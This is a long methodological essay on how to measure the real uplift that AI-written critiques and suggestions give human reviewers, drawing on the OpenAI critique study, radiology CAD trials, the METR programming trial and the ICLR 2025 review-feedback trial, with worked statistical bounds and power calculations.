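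Assisted labellers took slightly longer, and each additional critique was associated with about one extra minute. Saunders and colleagues report that this time difference disappears among labellers who found the same number of critiques. But the advice itself affects how many critiques labellers find, so an unassisted labeller who finds as many flaws as an assisted one may be a better reader or have an easier summary. The assisted labellers' results should instead be compared with what unassisted labellers would have found in the same amount of time.

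An earlier test in the same project suggests that the unassisted labellers would not have caught up. Unassisted labellers in that test found 0.74 critiques per summary in 6.27 minutes. Those who saw four AI critiques found 1.06 in 5.82 minutes, and those who saw eight found 1.31 in 6.26 minutes. Extra time therefore probably explains little of the gain in the main experiment, although a fixed time limit would have been better evidence. It would also help to know what people find when they work for much longer. The instructions asked labellers to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but without assistance they found the intended flaw only 27% of the time.

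Christiano would have preferred to test whether assistance makes people's overall judgements of summaries faster and more accurate. The researchers tried a similar test early on, in which labellers compared summaries and the pooled opinion of five people was used as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved the labellers' accuracy, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. Christiano thought a clear answer would take a huge amount of human work. As with CriticGPT, it was easier to show that people with assistance wrote more complete reviews than to show that they made better decisions.

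Both groups should have the same screen apart from the AI's advice, as a side experiment by Saunders and colleagues shows. The model supplied quotations to support its critiques, and highlighting them in the text saved labellers a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest stretches of wording shared by a critique and the text saved almost as much time, without the model having to choose quotations.

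Two features of OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) limit how far its results apply elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that the task was fairly easy, since people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The model had also learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of labellers, and its critiques were on average less helpful than theirs. It probably helped by making people more thorough, since it had little expertise that they lacked. A current model might add different kinds of findings, and its effect could be much larger or, for users who are already thorough, smaller.

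### Why counting accepted suggestions misleads

A company that offers an AI reviewer can easily count the suggestions its users accept, but this count can be a very poor measure of how many problems the AI helped them find. The OpenAI experiment shows how large the difference can be, because it recorded accepted critiques and also had an unassisted group.

Most of the critiques that assisted labellers submitted came from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3% of those. Saunders and colleagues describe the number of accepted critiques as "comparable" to the number that unassisted labellers found alone. If unassisted labellers found 100 critiques, the results would look roughly like this:

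| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques labellers wrote themselves | 100 | 50 |
| Critiques they accepted from the model | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

Labellers accepted 100 of the AI's critiques, but the total number of critiques rose by only 50, so counting acceptances gives about twice the real gain. The other 50 replaced critiques that labellers would have written themselves. Sometimes the model had already made the point, and sometimes labellers may have stopped looking once they had a respectable list.

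The factor of two is approximate, because "comparable" does not mean equal. If the total rose by half to 150 critiques and most of those came from the model, labellers must have accepted between 75 and 150 of the model's critiques, which is 1.5 to 3 times the gain of 50.

Christiano's post contains a typical case, which he picked at random from the misleading summaries. According to the summary, Israeli soldiers came to take away Yafa's mother. The model's critique was correct that they took Yafa's father. An assisted labeller would have been right to accept this critique, but an unassisted labeller found the same error.

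How much a tool's acceptance rate overstates its added value depends on the users. Experts who would have found every problem themselves may still accept dozens of correct suggestions because clicking is quicker than typing, but they gain no findings. Beginners who would have found nothing on their own gain a finding from every correct suggestion they accept. A tool can therefore have the same acceptance rate with both groups but add very different amounts of value.

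Counting acceptances can also understate the benefit. For example, a suggestion about one table may lead a user to check the next one and find another error. The comparison between groups includes such effects. It doesn't show which of the 100 accepted critiques labellers would have missed on their own, and it can only put bounds on how many labellers benefited.

### How many people and documents a study needs

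Suppose researchers want to repeat the test with misleading summaries and expect the share of people who find the planted problem to rise from 27% to 45%. If each person reviews one document, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value of a is 1.96 if researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and b is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. That chance is the study's power. The calculation is

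n = 7.85 × (0.197 + 0.248) / 0.18² ≈ 108

so the study needs about 216 people in total. The stricter 0.5% threshold raises this to 183 in each group. OpenAI's standard errors of 5 points correspond to about 80 independent judgements in the unassisted condition and 100 in the assisted one, slightly fewer than the formula requires.

Planning a study around the effect an earlier study found is risky, because published effects are often too large. If the true rise is only 9 points, from 27% to 36%, each group needs about 415 people. Researchers should plan for the smallest effect that would matter to them, but many studies are too small to detect it. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants. With 55 in each group and one judgement per person, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to about 52%, but will often miss smaller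 rises.

Having each person review several documents reduces the number of people but increases the number of judgements. A careful reader tends to do well on all of them, so ten judgements from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If each person reviews m documents in the same condition, researchers must multiply the number of judgements by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With ten documents each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 205 judgements, or 21 people. If the correlation is 0.3, it needs 400 judgements from 40 people. A researcher who ignored the correlation would recruit only 11 people and have far too much confidence in the result.

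The best number of documents per person depends on how hard people are to recruit. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on sample sizes in psychology, expresses the effort of recruiting someone as a number of extra trials and finds the combination of people and trials that reaches 80% power with the least total effort. If recruiting and training a reviewer takes as much effort as four reviews, and the correlation is 0.1, the best choice is 27 people in each group with six documents each. A crossover design usually needs even fewer people, because differences in general skill cancel out and only differences in how much people benefit from the advice remain.

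Documents cause the same problem as people. Some flaws are easier to find than others, and a study with a few unusual documents may give a result that does not hold for the next ones. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) make the general point that psychologists who show people a set of faces want conclusions that hold for other people and for other faces. The statistical analysis should therefore treat the documents as a sample from the many that researchers could have chosen, as *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains. If the two groups review different documents, and k people in a group review each one, the multiplier becomes

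1 + (m − 1)ρ + (k − 1)r

where r is the correlation between two people's judgements of the same document. With m and k both 10, and both correlations 0.1, each group needs about 300 judgements instead of 108.

Giving both groups the same documents removes differences in overall difficulty, but the advice may still help more on some documents than on others. This variation can be very large if everyone sees the same saved list. Suppose the AI's list names the planted problem in 40% of documents and raises the chance of finding it there by 45 points, but has no effect on the rest. The average effect is again 18 points, with a standard deviation of 22 points between documents. With ten documents, the standard error cannot fall below 22 / √10 ≈ 7 points even if thousands of people take part, so power cannot exceed about 73%. Reaching 80% power takes at least 12 documents, and in practice more,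 because the number of people is also limited.

*Power contours* describes this ceiling for any design in which the same people and items are combined. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for such designs. In simulations, studies designed with the formula for 90% power achieved between 87.8% and 90.2%. Researchers can also simulate their own study, using a small pilot to estimate how much people and documents vary.

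Large studies are difficult for reasons besides money. Drawing on a randomised trial of AI help with biology, the evaluation group METR (2026) identified a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, as the main barrier to more trials. Long trials also fit badly with the pace at which companies release new models.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. After volunteers tried out its protocol, the research team concluded that hypothesis tests made little sense for such work and that describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour would be more useful. Close observation of a few users can reveal why they reject good suggestions or stop looking for problems themselves, but it cannot reliably show how many more problems they found than they would have found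 alone. A small study that detects no difference should report how large a difference it could have missed.

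## Working out how many findings were due to the advice

In the misleading-summaries test by Saunders and colleagues, people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% of the time without them. These figures don't show how many of the assisted finds were due to the advice. It could be 18 of every 45, if people would have made the other 27 anyway. In principle it could also be all 45, if the advice made other people miss flaws they would have found alone.

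### Helped minus harmed

Each pairing of a person with a flaw is one case, and a, b, c and d are the shares of cases with each of the four combinations of Y1 and Y0.

| | Finds it without advice (Y0 = 1) | Misses it without advice (Y0 = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds it with advice (Y1 = 1) | a: found either way | b: helped | p₁ |
| Misses it with advice (Y1 = 0) | c: harmed | d: missed either way | 1 − p₁ |
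| Total | p₀ | 1 − p₀ | 1 |

"Harmed" means only that the advice made someone miss the flaw. A randomised experiment estimates the totals, with p₁ coming from the assisted group and p₀ from the unassisted one. It does not fill in the four cells, because nobody is in both groups. Subtracting one total from the other removes a:

p₁ − p₀ = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

The difference between the groups is therefore the share helped minus the share harmed. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data from such an experiment would not generally be enough to determine either share.

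The totals do limit what the cells can be. Since b equals p₁ − p₀ plus c, and c cannot be negative, b is at least p₁ − p₀. It is also part of the top row and of the middle column, so it cannot exceed either total:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with working out the matching bounds on harm in randomised trials. The bounds are as tight as the two totals allow, since every value between them is consistent with the data.

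With p₁ = 0.45 and p₀ = 0.27, the share helped is between 0.18 and 0.45, and the share harmed is between 0 and 0.27. The table shows both extremes and a middle case in which a person's result with advice is statistically independent of their result without it. An experiment would produce the same 45% and 27% in all three cases.

| | No harm | Independent results | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
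| Found either way | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Helped | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Missed either way | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Share of assisted finds due to the advice | 40% | 73% | 100% |

The right-hand column is hard to believe because it assumes that everyone who would have found the flaw alone misses it with the advice. More plausibly, people who would find a flaw alone are at least as likely as others to find it with advice, if only because some flaws are easier than others. This assumption rules out anything beyond the middle column and leaves a range of 40% to 73%. Liang and Wu mention earlier work that tightens the bounds with a similar assumption. An experiment that observes each person only once cannot verify such an assumption.

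Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With the experiment's standard errors of 5 points, the 95% interval for the 40% figure runs from roughly 8% to 61%. A larger study would narrow that interval, but the gap between 40% and 100% would remain.

### The probability of necessity

The share of assisted finds that were due to the advice, b / p₁, is called a probability of necessity in causal inference. *Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) introduced the name and defines it as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. Pearl credits the idea to Robins and Greenland, who had called it the "probability of causation" ten years earlier. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether an exposure caused a case of disease, and courts ask the same question when a plaintiff must show that an injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's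 action.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive its bounds. If researchers assign the advice at random, the lower one is

probability of necessity ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀ / p₁

provided that p₁ is at least p₀. Courts have often held an exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk, since the probability of necessity must then be above 50%. Assisted labellers found the flaw only 1.67 times as often as unassisted ones, so the advice would fail this test. That does not mean most of their finds would have happened anyway, because the true share could be well above the 40% minimum. To guarantee that more than half of the finds were due to the advice, assisted labellers would have had to find the flaw more than 54% of the time.

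Even an exact probability of necessity would be an average over all the finds, so it would not show which ones depended on the advice.

### The no-harm assumption

Exactly 40% of the findings were due to the advice if it never makes anyone miss a flaw they would have found without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Under it, c is zero, so the share helped equals p₁ − p₀ and the lower bound becomes the estimate. Anyone who reads a gain of 18 points as "18% of people benefited" is making this assumption, usually without saying so.

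AI suggestions can do harm even though users can ignore bad ones, because a list of suggestions affects where people look and when they stop looking. Users may check the places on the list carefully and skim the rest, or delete a correct point of their own because the AI did not make it.

Research on cancer screening provides good evidence that this happens. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people without medical training learned to look for cancers in breast X-rays, some of which had a computer-drawn box around a suspicious area. People missed very few cancers when the boxes were correct. When the computer failed to mark the cancer, or marked something else, they missed more cancers than they did when they never had boxes. Because the tool helped on some images and did harm on others,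 its average effect would depend on how often the boxes were right.

Kunar and Watson then tested whether warnings would help. A mild warning made no difference. A stronger warning with explicit instructions reduced the misses caused by wrong boxes when half of the images contained a growth. When only a tenth did, which is closer to real screening, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

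A bright box on an image probably draws attention more strongly than a written comment, and these volunteers had only ten seconds per image. Still, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that professional programmers who started from an AI review also concentrated on the places it flagged.

An experiment can refute the no-harm assumption but cannot confirm it. If assisted people find some type of flaw less often than unassisted people do, by more than chance would explain, the advice harmed someone. If they do at least as well on every type, larger benefits to some people may still hide harm to others. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) addresses the same problem in systems that make an expert choose from a shortlist of answers. If the shortlist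 omits the right answer, an expert who would have chosen it unaided is certain to be wrong. The frequency of such harm can be calculated exactly by assuming that removing wrong answers from a list never makes an expert fail on a case they would otherwise have got right, but nobody can verify this assumption. A weaker version, which concerns only average success rates, can be tested but gives only bounds on how often the harm occurs.

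### How often AI helped in METR's trial

The bounds can be so wide that they are almost useless for estimating how often a tool helps. Lijo reanalysed the data from METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time. The 16 programmers did 246 tasks in total, each once, either with or without AI, so no task has a time for both. Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 2.6% of the tasks or as many as 82.1%.

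This calculation extends the earlier bounds from finding a flaw to finishing sooner. A task counts as a success if it took no longer than a chosen cut-off, such as the time the programmer had forecast for it. The share of tasks that AI speeded up is then at least the success rate with AI minus the rate without it. The largest such difference across all cut-offs gives the 2.6%. The largest difference in favour of working without AI shows that AI slowed down at least 17.9% of tasks, so it speeded up at most 82.1%. These limits are known as Makarov bounds.

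An average slowdown could therefore mean that AI saved a little time on most tasks and wasted a lot on a few, or that it helped on almost none. Someone deciding which tasks to use AI for would want to know which is true, but can't find out from the trial. The range also leaves out sampling error, though taking fuller account of the programmers' forecasts could narrow the range.

The average slowdown depends on how one calculates it. Lijo reproduced METR's 19%, which describes the typical proportional change per task, but found that total hours rose by 24%. With a statistical method suited to so few programmers, the 95% interval for the 19% figure ran from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no slowdown, unlike METR's own interval of 1.6% to 39.0%.

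### Narrowing the bounds

Information about the flaws can help. Suppose half of the intended flaws were easy and half were hard, and that researchers calculate the bounds for each half and average them:

| | Found without advice | Found with advice | Helped, at least | Helped, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hard flaws | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| All flaws | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

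The overall rates are the same as before, but the maximum share helped falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so the advice now accounts for between 40% and 67% of assisted finds. The maximum falls for two reasons. Half the people find the easy flaws alone, so the advice can help at most the other half, and few people find the hard flaws even with the advice. If nobody ever finds a certain flaw alone, every assisted find of it is due to the advice.

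To raise the minimum, researchers need to separate flaws on which the advice helps from flaws on which it harms. An obvious way is to group flaws by whether the AI's list includes them. Suppose the list includes half of the flaws, and unassisted people find 27% of each group. Assisted people find 72% of the listed flaws but only 18% of the others, which again averages 45%. The advice must then have helped in at least 45% of the listed cases, or 22.5% of all cases, so at least half of the assisted finds were due to it. It must also have harmed in at least 9% of the unlisted cases, or 4.5% of all cases, so the no-harm assumption is false.

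The advice must not affect which group a flaw belongs to, so difficulty ratings should come from a pilot or from people outside the study. Researchers should also save one AI-written list per document in advance, because if the AI writes a new list for each user, they don't know what it would have given an unassisted person. Each group needs enough cases in both conditions. Liang and Wu prove that finer groups never widen the true bounds, but also that bounds estimated from a sample are too narrow on average. Splitting a small study into many groups can therefore make the results look more precise than they are.

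The gain may also be modest. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a breast cancer study of 192 patients. Grouping the patients lowered the upper bound on the share whose outcome depended on the treatment from 23.7% to 16.8%, but left the lower bound at zero. Deja also warns against using the same people's outcomes both to form the groups and to calculate the bounds, because such groups partly reflect chance. One remedy is to form the groups with half of the data and calculate the bounds with the other half.

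Researchers can try to observe both outcomes directly by measuring the same people repeatedly. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times over 16 months, first without AI and then with simulated AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. Each radiologist therefore gave answers with and without AI for every X-ray. Treating these as Y1 and Y0 means assuming that the radiologist remembered nothing and would have given the same unaided answer the second time. People are not that consistent, and a reader who misses a tumour in one session may spot it in the next without help, which would look like a benefit of the AI. Having some readers go through the images twice without AI would show how often answers change by themselves.

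A pre-exposure record, which lists what users found before seeing any advice, can lower the maximum much further. Suppose assisted users recorded the flaw before seeing the advice in 25% of cases and found it afterwards in another 20%. The advice cannot have caused the recorded finds, so it helped in at most 20% of cases. If an unassisted group with the same total time finds the flaw in 27% of cases, the minimum is still 18% (45% minus 27%), and the advice accounts for 40% to 44% of the assisted users' finds. This assumes that users would have kept their recorded findings if no advice had followed. The result applies only to advice that arrives after a first reading, which may do less harm than advice shown from the start. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers missed fewer cancers when they searched an image before seeing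 the computer's marks.

People may read less thoroughly the first time if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which readers who expected computer marks looked at less of the image beforehand than readers who expected none. This leaves more for users to find afterwards, so the 20% would still be a valid maximum for the share helped, but the true figure could be far lower.

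## Recording what users notice before they see the advice

The foundation reviewer wrote her notes before opening the AI's list, so they are a pre-exposure record. Anyone can use them to identify the confirming suggestions without relying on her memory.

In a study that uses such records, each user first examines the material alone for a set time and submits a list of problems. The software locks the list so that the user can't add a point later and believe it was there all along. The user then sees the AI's suggestions and writes a revised list. Raters compare each suggestion with the locked list and decide whether the user already had it. They should not know which suggestions the user accepted, because that could influence what they count as new.

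Each entry should say what is wrong and where. "The statistics look weak" could match almost any suggestion about the analysis, but "the test treats pupils in the same class as unrelated" matches only one.

Researchers also have to decide whether users may delete their own findings after seeing the advice. Radiologists disagree about this, according to *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*. That study let readers withdraw a finding after seeing the computer's marks, then repeated the analysis as if they could only add findings. Allowing deletions is better for a study of advice, because comparing users' lists from before and after the advice then shows when they drop a correct point.

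### Judges, advisors and X-rays

Psychologists use a similar method, the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice. A person (the judge) answers a question, hears an advisor's answer and then gives a final one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used this method with 348 participants and AI advisors. In one task, participants read a short profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI models, each correct 70% of the time, and answered again. The change in their answers shows how far each participant followed the advice.

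In such experiments, everything the participant needs is on one screen, so another minute of thought may change little. Someone searching a report for flaws usually has another page to check, so they are more likely to improve on their first attempt without advice.

In a sequential reading study, a radiologist examines a scan, records a judgement, sees which places the computer has marked as suspicious, and records another judgement. The study therefore captures each case in which the radiologist missed a cancer and then found it after seeing the marks. This is useful because computer marks can only add cancers that radiologists miss, and these are rare. In a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, put them at fewer than one in every 1,000 women screened.

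Comparing clinics before and after they adopt the software can hide these cases. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, gives the example of a clinic that finds 800 cancers a year and learns of 200 more in women whose scans it had called clear, so it appears to detect 80% of cancers. The software then finds 100 tumours that would otherwise have gone undetected until a later screening, and the rate becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The rise is only 1.8 points because nobody knew about the corresponding 100 missed tumours in the year before. Counting them would lower the earlier rate to 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and raise the improvement to about 9 points.

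An organisation that adopts an AI reviewer can make the same mistake if it calculates the share of known errors that its staff catch each year, because its records don't include the errors that everyone missed before the tool arrived.

Sequential studies compare the same scans with and without the software, and Levman concludes that researchers can therefore be confident in them. But the radiologist is also looking at each scan for a second time when using the software, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the second look.

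### What a second look finds without advice

People often notice more when they re-examine something, even without help. In a before-and-after comparison, these extra findings look like effects of the advice. Researchers can correct for this with a second-look control, a group that re-examines the material for the same time but receives no advice.

Radiology studies have often not controlled for the effect of a second look. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of mammograms, acknowledged that readers might do better the second time because they could recall the images. It did not consider this a major bias, because the readers worked fast and recalling an image need not make anyone more accurate. However, a second look can help even a reader who remembers nothing, by giving them another chance to notice a faint shadow. In *Diagnostic performance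 with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays without computer marks and then again with them. The study states that it did not statistically control for repeated exposure or reading order.

The usual alternative is independent reading, in which the same people read the scans with and without marks in separate sessions, with long gaps between them to help readers forget the scans. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers interpreted the same colon CT scans three times, at least a month apart: once unaided, once with marks from the start, and once with marks after a first reading. A gap may work less well for written material, because someone who has found a contradiction in a report is likely to remember it.

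*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* compared the two designs using data from readers who had done both kinds of unaided reading. In the larger of its two datasets, 19 readers looked for polyps in colon scans from 100 patients. The table shows the percentage of affected colon segments they identified.

| When the unaided reading took place | Unaided | With computer marks | Gain in points (95% interval) |
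|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate session | 46.5% | 51.7% | 5.2 (1.2 to 9.3) |
| Just before seeing the marks | 48.7% | 51.7% | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.6) |

The study concludes that the estimated effect is similar with either design and that sequential reading may save time and money. The interval for sequential reading is less than half as wide, because a reader's two judgements of a scan are more alike when one directly follows the other. Separate sessions would need roughly seven times as much data to be equally precise. But the two estimates, 5.2 and 3.0, are far enough apart that someone deciding whether to buy the software might care about the difference.

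Neither row shows how much the second look contributed, because both use the same aided readings, which came after an unaided look at the same scan. Separating the effect of the marks from that of the second look would have required some readers to look twice without marks.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a set of documents contains 100 real problems, and users list 40 of them on their first reading. The AI then correctly raises 45 problems, 22 already on the users' lists and 23 new. Users accept all 22 of the suggestions that match their lists and 20 of the new ones. They also find five more problems on their own and delete nothing, so they finish with 65. A control group that takes a second look without the AI goes from 40 problems to 50 in the same time.

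| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it tells a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 22 + 20 | 42 | How many of the AI's correct points users agreed with |
| New suggestions accepted | 20 | 20 | How many points users took from the AI that they had not written down |
| Before-and-after gain | 65 − 40 | 25 | How much the advice and a second look added together |
| Gain net of the second look | 25 − 10 | 15 | How much the advice added to a second look of the same length |

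Only the figure of 15 estimates what the advice added beyond what users would have found by taking a second look on their own. The number of accepted suggestions is nearly three times as large.

The before-and-after gain of 25 is also useful if people would otherwise hand in their first list, because adopting the tool would then give the organisation 25 more findings. But the organisation could get ten of those without AI by telling people to read everything twice.

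The number of new suggestions accepted is higher than the uplift because users would have found some of those problems anyway. If the researchers saved the AI's suggestions in advance, raters can check how many of those problems the control group found on its second look. Suppose the control group's ten extra findings include four of the 23 new problems the AI raised. Assisted users found 20 of those 23, so the advice added 16. On the remaining 37 problems, which neither the AI nor the first lists had mentioned, assisted users found five and the control group six. The advice reduced findings there by one, perhaps because users were going through the AI's list when they would otherwise have been reading. Subtracting that one from the 16 again gives a total uplift of 15.

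The first list can also reduce the number of people a study needs. Good readers tend to write long lists both before and after the advice, and researchers can adjust the final scores for this. If the correlation between first and final scores is r, the adjustment multiplies the required number of people by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, a study needs about half as many people.

### The ICLR 2025 trial

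A large randomised trial has used submitted work as a record of what users noticed before they saw AI advice. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers first submitted a complete review of a paper. About an hour later, an AI system privately sent some of them comments on their reviews. They could revise the review or ignore the comments. Reviewers in the control group received no comments but could revise until the same deadline.

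Before reviewing began, the researchers had randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. None of the reviews in the first group would get feedback, half would in the second, and all would in the third. The system, built on the now-superseded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

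The researchers chose not to have the system suggest new criticisms, so the trial tested whether advice improves how reviewers express what they have noticed, not whether it helps them notice more.

| | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 22,364 | 22,467 |
| Reviews that received feedback | 0 | 18,946 |
| Reviews revised | 2,103 | 5,031 of those that received feedback |
| Average increase in length | 7 words | 21 words |
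| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |

Thakkar and colleagues report that 26.6% of reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The comparison is not quite randomised because another 3,521 reviews were selected but got no feedback, mostly because the AI judged them good enough already, while similar reviews remain in the control group. Counting everyone selected, at least 22.4% revised, so the difference is at least 13 points instead of 17. At least 58% of the revisions in the selected group would not have happened without the feedback programme, according to the bound on the probability of necessity.

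The control group's 9.4% shows that some people revise their work without advice. But the group was only a partial second-look control, because nobody asked these reviewers to look again, whereas the feedback also reminded reviewers that they could still improve their reviews. A third group that got only a reminder to reread their review would have shown how much the reminder achieved by itself.

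The measured gain in length depends heavily on which reviewers are counted. Those who revised after getting feedback added 80 words on average, but reviewers who choose to revise may be unusually conscientious. Being selected for feedback added 14 words, and this estimate avoids that bias because selection was random.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the sample included only reviews by reviewers who had received three or four comments and followed more than 60% of them. The researchers did not compare versions of the control group's reviews, which may also have improved with revision. The result is good evidence that reviewers who followed the advice improved their text, but it does not show how much the feedback raised the quality of reviews overall.

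Reviewers followed 12,222 of the 69,836 comments, by an AI judge's estimate. They would probably have made some of those changes to their reviews anyway. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the conference's reviewers and interviewed nine for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* The respondents were probably more engaged than most reviewers, since 56.9% reported revising, more than twice the rate in the trial. Even so, 78.4% had intended to revise, so many did not follow through. Of the 19 who described their changes, nine had added material such as explanations or examples, and others had mostly made their wording clearer or their requests more concrete. One interviewee's review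 grew from about 200 words to 250, though he did not find the feedback very useful.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Some reviewers found the comments generic or redundant, while others considered the job done. One said, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." This is a problem for pre-exposure records in general, because a user who ignores a new, correct suggestion might have accepted it before handing anything in.

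### How committing first changes behaviour

Asking people for their own answer first can change how they use the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, were present. Eleven saw an AI system's conclusions together with each X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise their diagnosis.

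The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's advice, or about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of those changes, they added a finding the AI had flagged. Someone who compared only their first and final answers would conclude that the AI had very little influence.

The AI had more influence on the radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start. They reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own judgements first. They were only slightly more accurate, with 91% of their judgements correct compared with 90%. The AI's own accuracy was 94%. On findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, those who saw the AI's conclusions from the start were correct slightly more often when it was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

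The two groups saw the same AI output, but the radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it called it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others. With so few radiologists, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Recording a provisional diagnosis did not make the work slower, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

The reluctance to revise may be particularly strong among experts. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) review research on both workflows and conclude that answering first reduces people's reliance on wrong advice, but that experts who answer first may also ignore good advice. They cite an earlier experiment by Fogliato and others in which the participants, who were not experts, were 65% more likely to revise their answers if they had answered before seeing the AI's.

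Whether working alone first helps can also depend on the time available. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use an AI model for an essay task and how long they had. With enough time, people who got the AI late came closest to matching those who had none, while those who had it early or throughout tended to do worse. Late access also reduced one-sidedness, because people could check for viewpoints they had overlooked. Under time pressure, people with early or continuous access wrote the best essays, and late access helped very little. A study that allows 30 minutes for the first list and five for the advice may therefore find almost no gain only because users had too little time to use the suggestions.

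When people can choose when to consult an AI, some prefer to think first. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. The product was either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half of the teams had an AI assistant they could consult at any time. They used it less while generating their first ideas than later, when grouping ideas or proposing remedies. One participant said that nobody in the team wanted it "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time. One person admitted that time pressure made the team "less critical of what the tool said".

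For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas than teams without it, and raters scored those ideas higher on most measures of quality, though not on novelty. For the kidney system, quality improved much less. Fewer than a quarter of the AI-assisted teams' ideas came directly from the AI. However, each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI access had only one team, so one unusually productive team could account for much of a difference. Teams also chose when to use the AI instead of being randomly assigned to use it early or late, so the workshops show when people wanted help but not whether help would have added more at another time.

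A before-and-after study suits an AI that checks completed work. If people will normally see the AI's suggestions from the start, the study also needs one group that works that way and another that works unaided for the same total time. Comparing only these two groups' final lists avoids any effect of asking people for a list before they see the advice.

### Lists that leave things out

Users may notice a flaw but leave it off the locked list because it seems trivial, they are unsure of it, or they run out of time. If the AI then raises that flaw, raters will classify the suggestion as new when it only confirms what the user had noticed. In the invented example, if users had already noticed four of the 20 supposedly new problems they accepted from the AI, the AI told them about only 16 they had not seen.

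Users may not bother to write down everything they notice, so researchers can ask them to list every suspicion, however minor, and rate their confidence in each. They can then count how many entries match the advice, first using all entries and then only the confident ones. Letting users highlight passages or think aloud also catches points they would not write up, though it may make them read more carefully than usual. If researchers can collect these records from only some users, they can use the records to correct everyone's survey answers.

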